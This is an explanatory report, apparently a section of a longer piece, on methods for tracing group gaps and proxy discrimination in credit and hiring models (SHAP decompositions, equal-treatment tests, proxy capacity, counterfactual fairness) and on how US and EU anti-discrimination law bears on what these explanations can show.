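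## Which methods test for proxy use or explain a group gap more directly?

Several methods can trace a measured gap in decisions between groups to particular inputs, and others can show which inputs carry information about the sensitive feature. Telling indirect use of that feature apart from ordinary prediction is harder because it requires either causal assumptions or a human judgment about which inputs are legitimate. Almost all of these methods also require knowing each person's group.

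### Dividing the gap among the inputs

SHAP values can explain a gap as well as a prediction. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, sets out the method in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the software's documentation. By local accuracy, each person's prediction is the average prediction plus the attributions of all the inputs. If we average this over group $a$, do the same for group $b$ and subtract, the average prediction cancels:

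$$E[f\mid a]-E[f\mid b]=\sum_i\big(E[\phi_i\mid a]-E[\phi_i\mid b]\big).$$

The analyst needs the model and a sample of people with their groups. The result is a chart with one bar per input, and the bars add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions. LIME scores don't add up to the prediction, so they can't replace SHAP values here.

In the model that approves only northern postcodes, interventional SHAP gives postcode +50 points for northerners and −50 for southerners. Postcode's average contribution is +40 in group A, where 90% live in the north, and −40 in group B. The difference is 80 points, so postcode accounts for the whole gap and group for none of it. Conditional SHAP would instead assign 40 points to postcode and 40 to group. If the lender used steady income rather than postcode, and income were as strongly associated with group, interventional SHAP would give income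 the same 80 points. The bar shows which input produces the gap, but not whether the lender is justified in using it.

Lundberg tests the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default doesn't depend on sex. When he makes the data understate women's incomes by up to $30,000, the model predicts more defaults among women, and income accounts for the difference. He points out that the chart would look the same if women really earned less.

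The bars can also reveal errors that offset each other. In one scenario, the data understate women's job histories and record too few of their defaults. The model can learn the second error from an input that correlates with sex, a score for purchases of "brand X". Men and women get about the same average predicted risk, but the chart has two long bars in opposite directions. Lundberg then adds sex to the inputs. The brand X bar moves entirely to sex, while the job history bar stays. He concludes that wrong labels caused the part that moved and a badly measured input caused the part that stayed. That inference holds in a simulation where sex has no real effect. If women defaulted less often for reasons the lender hadn't recorded, the bar would move too. On real data, the comparison could therefore expose brand X as a proxy without showing that the labels are wrong.

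*Explainability for fair machine learning* reaches the same decomposition by using Shapley values to divide the gap itself among the inputs. It also extends the method to other fairness criteria. If the analyst averages the attributions only over people with the same true outcome, the bars add up to a gap in equalized odds. For the perfect predictor that approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the input's bar is 20 points for demographic parity and zero for equalized odds, because every good payer gets the same attribution.

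The paper applies this to the census model that researchers retrained to stop depending on sex. The bar for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184 because the bars for marital status and relationship grew. A developer can shrink one bar by shifting the model's reliance to a proxy, but the total shrinks only if the gap does. The researchers also corrected a version of the model to equalise its predictions. The bar for sex was still substantial in that version, but the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs, so the average predictions for men and women were nearly equal.

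### Gaps that averages miss

The equation for the gap covers only average predictions. In an example by Mougan and colleagues, a score is $x_1-x_2$, and a coin flip sets each input to 0 or 1. People whose two inputs match form one group, and everyone else forms the other. Everyone in the matching group scores 0, while half of the other group score 1 and half score −1. Both groups average 0, and every bar is zero. Yet a lender that approved only positive scores would approve nobody in the matching group and half of the other group. The analyst could find this gap by applying SHAP to the approvals instead of the scores.

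The cutoff may not be known when a lender reviews a model. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, by researchers at Discover Financial Services, therefore compares the groups' whole distributions of scores. It measures the gap as

$$W=\int |F_a(t)-F_b(t)|\,dt,$$

where $F_a(t)$ is the share of group $a$ with a score of at most $t$. For scores between 0 and 1, this is the gap in approval rates averaged over every possible cutoff. The method reports cutoffs that favour each group separately. In the coin example, $W$ is 1, with half coming from low cutoffs that favour the matching group and half from high cutoffs that favour the other.

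One version of the method explains $W$ by comparing each input's attributions between the groups. In the coin example, both inputs have the same distribution of attributions in both groups, so neither would appear responsible. The other version calculates $W$ for every subset of inputs and applies the Shapley formula to the results. That gives each input half of the gap, which is right because only their combination separates the groups.

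### Shapley values for groups

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley formula twice. It first treats the groups as players and divides a measure such as the approval rate between them, then divides each group's share among the inputs. The measure is relative to a random classifier, so if that classifier approves half of all applicants, an approval rate of 60% counts as 1.2.

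For two groups, the shares are

$$\varphi_a=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{all})+v(a)-v(b)\big],\qquad \varphi_b=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{all})+v(b)-v(a)\big].$$

The shares differ by $v(a)-v(b)$, which is the ordinary gap on a different scale. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and equal numbers apply, the shares are 0.675 and 0.375. The difference of 0.3 is the 15-point gap divided by 50%. The paper's equivalence between equal shares and demographic parity is therefore correct, but the first step adds no information beyond the approval rates. The same is true of its versions based on error rates and on the reliability of predictions.

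The second step is more useful. Suppose income raises approvals for both sexes, but more for men, while marital status raises approvals for men and lowers them for women. Reducing the influence of income would narrow the gap by lowering approvals for everyone, whereas reducing the influence of marital status would lower them for men and raise them for women. The gap decomposition gives only the difference between the groups. In a linear model, the underlying SHAP values can't show that an input helps both groups either, because they average zero over everyone.

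Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested the framework on census income data, using the Shapley value and four other rules for dividing a payoff. All five detected a gap between men and women, and most indicated that age and weekly hours counted against women and that marital status counted against men. On the same dataset, *Explainability for fair machine learning* found that marital status was a major source of men's higher rate of high-income predictions. The two papers use different models and remove inputs in different ways, so each could be right about its own model. But their disagreement is a reason not to treat the direction of one bar as a fact about the data.

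### Explaining gaps in errors

Some lenders may care more about unequal errors than unequal approvals. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) measure each person's error as the distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. They rank these errors and compare their distribution between groups. They shuffle the group labels to see how large a difference chance would produce, then remove one input at a time to see how the disparity changes.

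They found unequal errors between groups in all four types of model they tried on US mortgage data, and concluded that no single input was responsible. These data record whether lenders approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid, so equal errors would show only that a model reproduces past lending decisions equally well for each group.

Hurlin and colleagues, cited by Atif and Giudici, found that removing an input and retraining the model doesn't necessarily restore fairness, partly because correlated inputs can replace the one removed. Neutralising the input's effect in the existing model sometimes worked better.

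### Do the attributions reveal a person's group?

Mougan and colleagues propose a different test, called equal treatment. It checks whether someone could guess a person's group from the full set of that person's SHAP values, rather than how large each bar is. A model provides equal treatment when the set of SHAP values $\phi(X)$ is independent of the group $Z$, written $\phi(X)\perp Z$.

The auditor splits the data into three parts and trains the model on the first, unless it is already trained. On the second, the auditor calculates everyone's SHAP values and trains another model, the "inspector", to predict group from them. The auditor then tests the inspector on the third. If the SHAP values are independent of group, every inspector has an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment. The inspector's coefficients show which SHAP values it used to predict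 group.

Equal treatment guarantees demographic parity for the score. The score is the sum of the attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions are jointly independent of group, their sum is too. But demographic parity doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose one group typically gains 10 points for income and loses 10 for job history, while the other loses 10 for income and gains 10 for job history. Their scores could be identical even though the inspector could tell the groups apart perfectly from the attributions.

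In simulations, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation between group and an input the model used. When the outcome didn't depend on that input, the model learned not to use it, and the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5. An inspector trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive, because those inputs contained information about group that the model didn't use. So the test improves on checking only for redundant encoding.

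Mougan and colleagues also tried it on four prediction tasks from US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups. The table gives some of their results. The last column is for an inspector that used only the model's score and so tests demographic parity.

| Prediction task and groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Income, Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Income, White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
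| Income, Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Employment, Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Long commute, Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address as last year, Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

In the last three rows, group is almost impossible to predict from the scores but much easier to predict from the attributions. For income, education was among the inputs that contributed most to the difference. Interventional and conditional SHAP gave nearly the same results in a comparison with linear models (both had an AUC of 0.7364 for income), probably because the inspector uses all the attributions together, however SHAP divides the credit. LIME gave similar results in simulations but was slower and less stable.

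However, the name "equal treatment" overstates what the test shows. The inspector's AUC would be 0.9 whether the lender used northern postcode or steady income. Even the perfect predictor fails, with an AUC of 0.6, because more people in group A repay. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their idea with blind review of scientific papers, where reviewers judge only quality. If papers from one country were better on average, reviewers who judged quality perfectly would fail the test.

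An AUC near 0.5 can also mean that the inspector failed to detect a real difference. In one set of census experiments, a decision-tree inspector reached 0.63 on a model for which logistic regression reached 0.82. Logistic regression would miss the difference in the coin example, since neither attribution is informative without the other. The published procedure also leaves out the sensitive feature's own attribution. If a model took 5 points off for being a woman and every other input were unrelated to gender, the inspector would not detect the penalty, so an auditor has to check direct use separately.

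### Looking for proxies inside a program

A test for proxy use needs to find something associated with the group that also affects the decision. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define proxy use by these two conditions in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. They treat a model as a program made of smaller calculations. A calculation is a proxy if its result is strongly associated with the sensitive feature, and the program uses it if changing the result often changes the decision. They measure this influence by replacing one person's result with that of someone chosen at random.

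In the northern-postcode model, the calculation "lives in the north" matches group membership 90% of the time, and replacing it changes the decision half the time. The approach can also find proxies made of many weak inputs. In the earlier example with 21 yes-or-no features, no single feature is a strong proxy, but the program contains the calculation "at least 11 yeses", which matches group membership 83% of the time and determines every decision.

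The analyst needs access to the model's internal rules. The method would also find that steady income is associated with group membership and influences decisions. Datta and colleagues therefore have a person decide whether each suspicious calculation is an acceptable use of the information. If it isn't, their repair procedure replaces the calculation with a constant.

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes a method for cases where nobody can run the model on altered inputs, or where people make the decisions with only partial help from a model. It estimates each input's "potential" contribution to the gap from recorded data alone, by measuring the information about group membership that the input shares with the decision. The contribution is only "potential" because an input can share this information even if no person or model used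 it.

### Measuring how much an input could reveal

Sharma's framework examines the inputs without looking at the model at all. It measures proxy capacity, the extent to which an input reveals group membership. As the women's college example showed, an overall correlation can miss a few very revealing values. Sharma therefore finds the value or range of an input $X$ with the highest share of group members, and calls the input a proxy if

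$$\max_R P(Z=1\mid X\in R)\ge T,\qquad T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

Here $R$ is a range of values, $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants, and $B$ is how many times more common those values must be among group members than among other applicants. With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because the values would have to be about 614 times more common among its members than among other applicants.

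In simulations, the test found proxies that other measures missed. One input revealed group membership only within a narrow range of values. The share of group members in that range reached 86%, above the threshold of 83%, but the input's overall correlation with the group was 0.02. On the 1994 census data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for the category "Asian-Pacific Islander". Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked birth in the United States above birth in those countries.

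The result depends heavily on $B$. Northern postcodes are nine times as common in group A as in group B, so the test would miss this proxy at $B=19$, even though the resulting approval rates are 90% and 10%. Each of the 21 weak features has a ratio of only 1.5. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers single inputs and that several can reveal group membership together. Sharma suggests choosing $B$ by reference to inputs that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores. A lender that did this would be basing its standard on existing practice, whether or not it was fair.

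Instead of deleting a proxy, the framework can also train a second model to adjust it, using the applicant's other inputs, so that no range of its values reveals too much about group membership. In California census data, at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to a racial category that made up 12% of the sample. With $B=3$, that made education a proxy. Deleting education reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment substantially lowered education's proxy capacity while preserving between 51% and 89% of its contribution to AUC. This doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, because the other inputs may still identify the group in combination. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

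### Comparing models trained with and without the sensitive feature

If the sensitive feature is available during training, a developer can check whether removing it makes the model use other inputs in its place. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) defines induced discrimination as a change in the influence of inputs associated with the sensitive feature when that feature is removed.

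Their example is a loan officer who sets interest rates using salary $x_1$ and race $z$, but not postcode $x_2$:

$$y=\beta_0-x_1-z.$$

Suppose race is unrelated to salary but has a correlation of $r$ with postcode, and every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on these decisions without race learns

$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2.$$

Postcode had no influence on the officer, who never looked at an address, but it has an influence of $r$ on the model trained on the officer's decisions. The model has learned redlining, the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods and thereby to the racial groups that live there.

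To prevent this, Grabowicz and colleagues first train a model with the sensitive feature, so that race doesn't have to act through postcode. They then remove its influence while preserving the influence of the other inputs. One way is to average the full model's predictions over the values of the sensitive feature, using the same weights for everyone:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{z} P(z)\,\hat f(x,z).$$

In the example, this gives $\beta_0-x_1$, which is how an officer who ignored race would set the rate.

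This comparison can distinguish two inputs that SHAP scores alike. In the earlier table of invented repayment rates, a model using only postcode and a model using only steady income both predicted 76% and 44%. Adding group to the postcode model removes postcode's influence, because 80% of group A and 40% of group B repay wherever they live. Averaging over group then gives everyone a prediction of 60%. Adding group to the income model leaves the predictions at 76% and 44%. Postcode was therefore standing in for group, and income wasn't. The income model's average predictions would still differ by about 26 points between the groups, because the method is meant to remove proxy use, not every gap.

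On real data, the answer depends on whether the model includes everything relevant. Grabowicz and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the inputs and the decisions. If group A repays more often because of savings that the lender hasn't recorded, the full model will attribute the effect of savings to group membership. Averaging over group then removes useful information as well as discrimination. Averaging would also replace the 10-point correction for the college's inaccurate test with 5 points for every applicant.

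Grabowicz and colleagues tested existing methods for training fair models and found that some induced discrimination through other inputs or discriminated in the opposite direction. Their own methods kept relatively high accuracy, prevented direct discrimination and reduced several measures of disparity.

Ferrara's thesis describes CONDOR, a related test for systems that rank people, which an auditor can run without access to the model. It removes whatever the task-relevant inputs can predict from both the ranking and the group labels, then checks whether what is left of the two is associated. An association suggests that people with the same relevant qualifications get different ranks depending on their group. But the auditor has to decide which inputs are relevant. If postcode counts as relevant, the northern-postcode model passes the test, because postcode explains every decision.

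### Changing a person's group

The simplest test for direct use is to flip the sensitive feature on each application and rerun the model. Unlike a SHAP average, this shows which applicants' decisions depend on that feature.

Counterfactual explanations extend this idea to other inputs by identifying the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) use them in *PreCoF*. If the explanations often involve changing the sensitive feature, the model uses it directly. To detect indirect use, they train a model without the sensitive feature and look for inputs that appear more often in the explanations for one group than for the other. If changing occupation would reverse the refusal for many women but few men, occupation may be a proxy for gender. A person then has to judge whether using occupation is justified.

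That comparison can miss a proxy that affects everyone in the same way. In the northern-postcode model, every refused applicant gets the explanation "move north", so postcode appears in 100% of the explanations for both groups, even though the model refuses 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

Counterfactual fairness, introduced by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues in 2017, tests whether the prediction would be the same if a person had belonged to another group, including any resulting changes to education, job or income. This can detect indirect use of group membership through any of those changes, but the analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects the other variables.

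Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to such models in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of occupation assumes that the two are separate, so that someone could change the first and see what happens to the second. They argue that sex is a social category partly made up of expectations about work, family and behaviour. If so, an analyst could not change sex while holding those features fixed. Deciding which features belong to the category and which are its effects already involves a view about what counts as discrimination.

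One reply is that a model responds to an entry on a form, which anyone can change. Grabowicz and colleagues similarly note that a model is causal with respect to its own predictions, even if it misrepresents the world. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the flip test as long as the test is used only to show that the output depends on the entry. Like interventional SHAP, though, the flip test can create people who don't exist, such as a man whose relationship is listed as "wife".

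In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) offer another reply. They propose studying the effect of perceived race or sex, which can change even when a person's actual race or sex can't. Researchers do this when they send employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This works well for decisions about individual applicants, but a name can also suggest social class, so it is unclear which perception the employer responds to.

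Neither reply answers the objection to the broader question of what an applicant's income would have been if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness and Causal Shapley Values both depend on answers to such questions whenever they trace the effects of race or sex. The objection is much weaker for age and credit history, where the mechanism is that older people have had more time to borrow.

### What each method detects and what data it needs

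The table applies when the analyst uses interventional SHAP to explain the final decisions. "Group labels" means a record or estimate of each person's group.

| Method | Direct use | Indirect use | Group gap | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the sensitive feature | Yes | No | No | Ability to run the model |
| Shapley decomposition of the gap | Yes, through the bar for the sensitive feature | Locates inputs behind the gap, but can't show why they predict the outcome | Yes | Model and group labels, plus true outcomes for equalized odds |
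| Ranking prediction errors | No | Suggests inputs to investigate | Only in errors | Predictions, outcomes, group labels and retraining |
| Equal-treatment test | Needs a separate check | Flags any input the model uses that differs between groups | Detects differences in scores, even offsetting ones | Model and group labels |
| Proxy use inside a program | Yes | Yes, after a person judges each use | No | Internal rules and group labels |
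| Proxy capacity | No | Finds possible proxies, whether or not the model uses them | No | Inputs and group labels |
| Training with and without the sensitive feature | Yes | Yes, if no relevant factor is missing | Shows what remains after removal | Training data with outcomes and group labels |
| CONDOR | Can't separate it from indirect use | Yes, beyond the inputs judged relevant | No | Inputs, rankings and group labels |
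| PreCoF | Yes | Suggests possible proxies | No | Model and group labels |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | Yes, if the causal model is right | No | Causal model, data and group labels |

Group labels are often the hardest item to get. According to *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, US lenders can't use protected characteristics when training a credit model or making predictions, but their compliance departments may estimate race from surnames and addresses to assess fairness afterwards.

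Estimated labels make proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma gives the example of an estimate that assigns a 90% probability of membership to everyone in a group and 10% to everyone else. If 95% of the people with a certain input value belong to the group, the estimated share will be only 86%, below the 95% threshold. The auditor can lower the threshold to compensate if the estimate's errors are unrelated to the input under test. Postcode doesn't meet that condition because the estimate of race already uses the address.

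## Which cues do developers, auditors, decision-makers and affected people get?

Developers, auditors, decision-makers and affected people all get the same cue from a LIME or SHAP explanation: which inputs moved one prediction and by how much. The cue is most useful to developers, who can run further tests. Auditors also need group outcomes and group labels. A decision-maker such as a loan officer needs to know whether the recommendation is wrong, which the explanation doesn't show. A loan applicant can't infer a group pattern from her own case.

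The refused applicant from the first section had a 55% predicted chance of repaying, compared with an average of 70%. SHAP attributed −12 points to her debt, −6 to her years in her current job, +3 to her income and 0 to her gender. The lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, but her SHAP chart would look the same if the lender approved both equally often.

### What a developer can follow up

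A developer needs to find out whether the model depends on something it shouldn't, and why. If the bar for gender were −5 instead of 0, the developer would have good reason to suspect direct use and could look for the cause in the training data. A misleading bar also does less harm when a developer reads it than when others do, because the developer can change an entry and rerun the model, or retrain it without an input. The −6 for years in job needs such a check because women's career breaks make job history a proxy for gender, but a short job history may also predict default in its own right.

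The chart is a poor guide to what causes people to default. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other (median correlation about 0.20). They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, ranked the features with each method, and compared the rankings with the true weights over 500 runs.

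The rankings were almost perfect when features were independent, but median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In some runs it was negative. Sometimes one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose into it.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the methods' rankings with what drove the outcome, so a method would score worse for correctly showing that a model relied on a correlated substitute. Their test is therefore strong evidence against using a chart to explain why people default, but weaker evidence that the chart misrepresents the lender's model.

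They suggest reporting scores for groups of related features. In the earlier example with 21 weak proxies, a single bar of 50 points would replace 21 bars of about 2.4 and be much harder to overlook. But the developer would have to know which features belong together, and Cickovic and Serafino acknowledge that working this out can be a research task in itself.

### What an auditor needs besides the chart

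An auditor has to judge the lender's decisions as a whole. Even 10,000 charts wouldn't reveal the 15-point gap if the auditor didn't know which applicants were women. With group labels, the auditor could calculate the gap from the decisions alone and then use SHAP values to find which inputs contribute to it.

US lenders often lack those labels because they are generally not allowed to ask applicants for their sex or race. Exceptions include mortgage applications and tests that lenders run on themselves to look for discrimination. An auditor who relies on the lender's own charts can also be misled, because a party that controls a model can make its attributions look harmless.

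The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because its fairness depends on causal assumptions that observed data can't settle. That is a reason not to accept a chart as proof of fairness, but an auditor can still use one to find a fault, because a single application where changing the applicant's gender changes the decision is enough to prove that the model uses gender directly.

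### US law on credit and employment

The law determines what an auditor has to prove. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars US lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. The ban covers direct discrimination, known in law as disparate treatment. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable".

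A US lender that follows this rule doesn't use gender as an input, so its charts have no bar for gender. The missing bar adds no information beyond the list of inputs. The rule also prevents lenders from using race or sex to correct for an input that means different things in different groups, as the college did with its entrance test.

Age is the exception, and here an attribution can help. Regulation B requires a scoring system to treat the age of applicants 62 or over at least as favourably as that of the most favoured younger group. Suppose a model adds up points for each input, and SHAP gives age +2 for a 65-year-old and +5 for a 45-year-old. The lender is breaking the rule, even though +2 means the 65-year-old gets more points for age than the average applicant. The auditor has to compare SHAP values between ages, whatever their sign.

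Disparate impact is the other main theory of discrimination. In credit, Regulation B recognised disparate-impact claims for almost fifty years under an "effects test", which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed in a 2026 rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July.

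The CFPB reasons that ECOA does not mention the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. It also worries that lenders would consider race or sex to avoid liability. Opponents reply that committee reports show Congress wanted courts to look at effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

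The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. This prohibition doesn't cover most of the indirect use described so far, because a model can learn it without anyone intending it. The −6 on the applicant's chart shows that job history affected her prediction, but an auditor would need other evidence, such as emails or design documents, to show why the lender included it.

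The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The lawsuit Rouzer reported in October was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. The biggest changes are likely to be in credit cards, car finance and personal loans. The same 15-point gap could therefore support a federal claim against a mortgage lender but not, on the CFPB's reading, against a personal loan provider.

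States and the industry also disagree over what lenders should do about such gaps. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and employment. The same month, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The earlier results on base rates give this argument some support, because a lender may be unable to equalise approval rates without using group membership or a proxy for it. But lenders can sometimes narrow a gap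 by dropping an input that adds little accuracy.

In employment, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. A 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order affects what agencies enforce, but it can't repeal the statute, so workers can still sue. Title VII also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. An employer who used separate cutoffs to equalise hiring from a test would therefore risk breaking the law, even if that were the most accurate way to equalise it.

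### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar distinction but doesn't require intent for indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains that an organisation can defend a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group if it can show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights use similar definitions of indirect discrimination.

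A European bank whose model relied on job history might therefore have to justify a gap it never intended. It would need evidence that job history predicts repayment, and that the benefit is large enough to justify the harm to women. A SHAP bar can't establish either point. Retraining the model without job history would show how much accuracy the bank would lose and how much the gap would shrink.

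Here is what an attribution can contribute to the main legal questions about discrimination.

| Legal question | What an attribution contributes | What else the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use sex or race directly? | How much the feature affects predictions | The list of inputs, and any rules applied after the score |
| Does the model mark down older applicants for their age? | Scores for age that the auditor can compare between age groups | Reruns of the model with only age changed |
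| Did the lender use a neutral input in order to disadvantage a group? | Evidence that the input affects predictions | Evidence of intent |
| Does a neutral practice fall more heavily on one group? | The inputs behind a gap, once someone has measured it | Decisions and group labels |
| Can the lender justify the practice? | The inputs whose justification matters most | Evidence of accuracy, and of less harmful alternatives |

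### What a loan officer can check

The loan officer must decide whether this woman would repay, and the chart shows which facts to check. Her recorded debt may include a loan that belongs to someone with the same name. Her record may show one year in her job because she returned from maternity leave last year, although she has worked for the same employer for nine. An officer who finds such a mistake has a reason to distrust this recommendation, whether or not they trust the model in general.

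She should then correct the job history and rerun the model instead of adding 6 points to the prediction. A SHAP score is an average, so the correction could raise the prediction by more or less than 6 points.

If all the entries are correct, neither the chart nor the 15-point gap shows whether this refusal is a mistake. In the experiments described earlier, explanations that made people suspicious led them to override correct and incorrect recommendations at about the same rate.

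Overrides also create a legal risk. According to the CFPB commentary, disparate treatment could occur when people use discretion alongside a credit-scoring system. An officer who approves this applicant because her employment record is wrong is correcting a mistake, but one who approves her because the lender refuses too many women is using gender as a reason for the decision.

### What the applicant can learn from a refusal

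The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, whether it made a mistake, what she could change, and whether it treated her worse because she is a woman. ECOA entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal, and the 2026 rule left this right in place. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender that uses a credit-scoring system can give as reasons the factors on which she scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for applicants who only just passed.

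For a model that adds up points, SHAP's usual comparison with the average applicant gives the same result as the first method. The second method can rank the reasons differently. Suppose applicants who only just pass get, on average, −9 points for debt, +1 for years in job and −1 for income, which gives them a prediction of 61%.

| | Applicant's score | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
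|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −12 | −12 | −3 |
| Years in job | −6 | −6 | −7 |
| Income | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −6 |

Debt is the main reason in the first comparison, and job history is the main reason in the second. Both are accurate, but they would lead her to different conclusions about what to change. The difference also matters if she is worried about discrimination, because job history is a possible proxy for gender and only the second comparison puts it first. The lender must disclose the actual reasons even if their connection with repayment isn't obvious, but it doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against her.

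A woman refused a loan can use the lender's reasons to correct an error or reduce her debt. But she sees only one decision, so she can't tell from those reasons whether the lender refuses women more often than men. Zuiderveen Borgesius identifies this difficulty as a weakness of European discrimination law, which requires a victim to show that a neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group before the organisation has to justify it.

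Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh are more optimistic in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*. They imagine refusal letters that list the three factors with the largest SHAP scores. One job applicant's letter cites less than three years of experience in technology, attendance at an all-female college, and no Java programming experience. She could immediately recognise the college as a proxy for gender. They argue that such a letter could help to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the company would have to rebut.

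A loan applicant's letter in the same paper is harder to interpret. It cites the age of her oldest bank account, her four credit cards and her lack of a property loan. To see a connection with gender, she would have to know that discrimination has contributed to a gap in property ownership between men and women.

The first letter would be valuable evidence, but it proves less than Fahimi and colleagues suggest. They call the college one of the decisive factors, yet the company might have rejected her for her lack of experience anyway. They also say the explanation could document a systematic disadvantage for equally qualified women, but one letter can't show that.

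One suggestion is that people share their letters with civil society organisations, some of which already collect reports of algorithmic discrimination. Pooling letters could reveal that an employer repeatedly marks applicants down for attending women's colleges. But 1,000 letters from rejected women would not show how often the employer rejects men. The organisation would still need the number of applicants and successful applicants in each group.

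Fahimi and colleagues also ask what should happen once someone finds a proxy. If the data misrepresent women because of inequality, they want the company to fix the system. If the data accurately describe an unjust world, they call for political change, such as a fairer distribution of property. They place the property loan in the second category and say that using the proxy is lawful. However, under indirect discrimination law, that depends on whether the bank can justify using it. They recognise that the two kinds of bias are hard to tell apart, and a SHAP score would be the same for both.

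People also differ in their ability to act on an explanation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the term "epistemic fairness" to mean that different groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations, and reports that no existing metric measures it. Two applicants could receive equally accurate explanations, but only one might know what a proxy is or be able to afford a lawyer.

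In the EU, applicants also have a right to a meaningful explanation of the procedure behind an automated credit assessment, according to a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice. The court indicated that a formula alone isn't enough, but that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A statement such as "with two more years in your job, you would have been approved" fits that description better than a score of −6.

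Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, so an applicant would need to check the current text before relying on Article 86. The right covers only an applicant's own case and doesn't entitle her to the approval rates for men and women.

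### Should lenders use interpretable models instead?

Deck and colleagues recommend treating explanations as one of many tools for studying fairness. They ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to state which method provides it, what kind of fairness it serves, how, and for whom. There is a good case for keeping LIME and SHAP on those terms. A test that changes gender on an application can only find a problem that somebody already suspects, whereas an attribution chart can draw attention to an input that nobody thought to test, such as the word "Posting" in a model that sorts newsgroup posts. The methods also work on a model bought from another company, whose internal rules the lender may never see.

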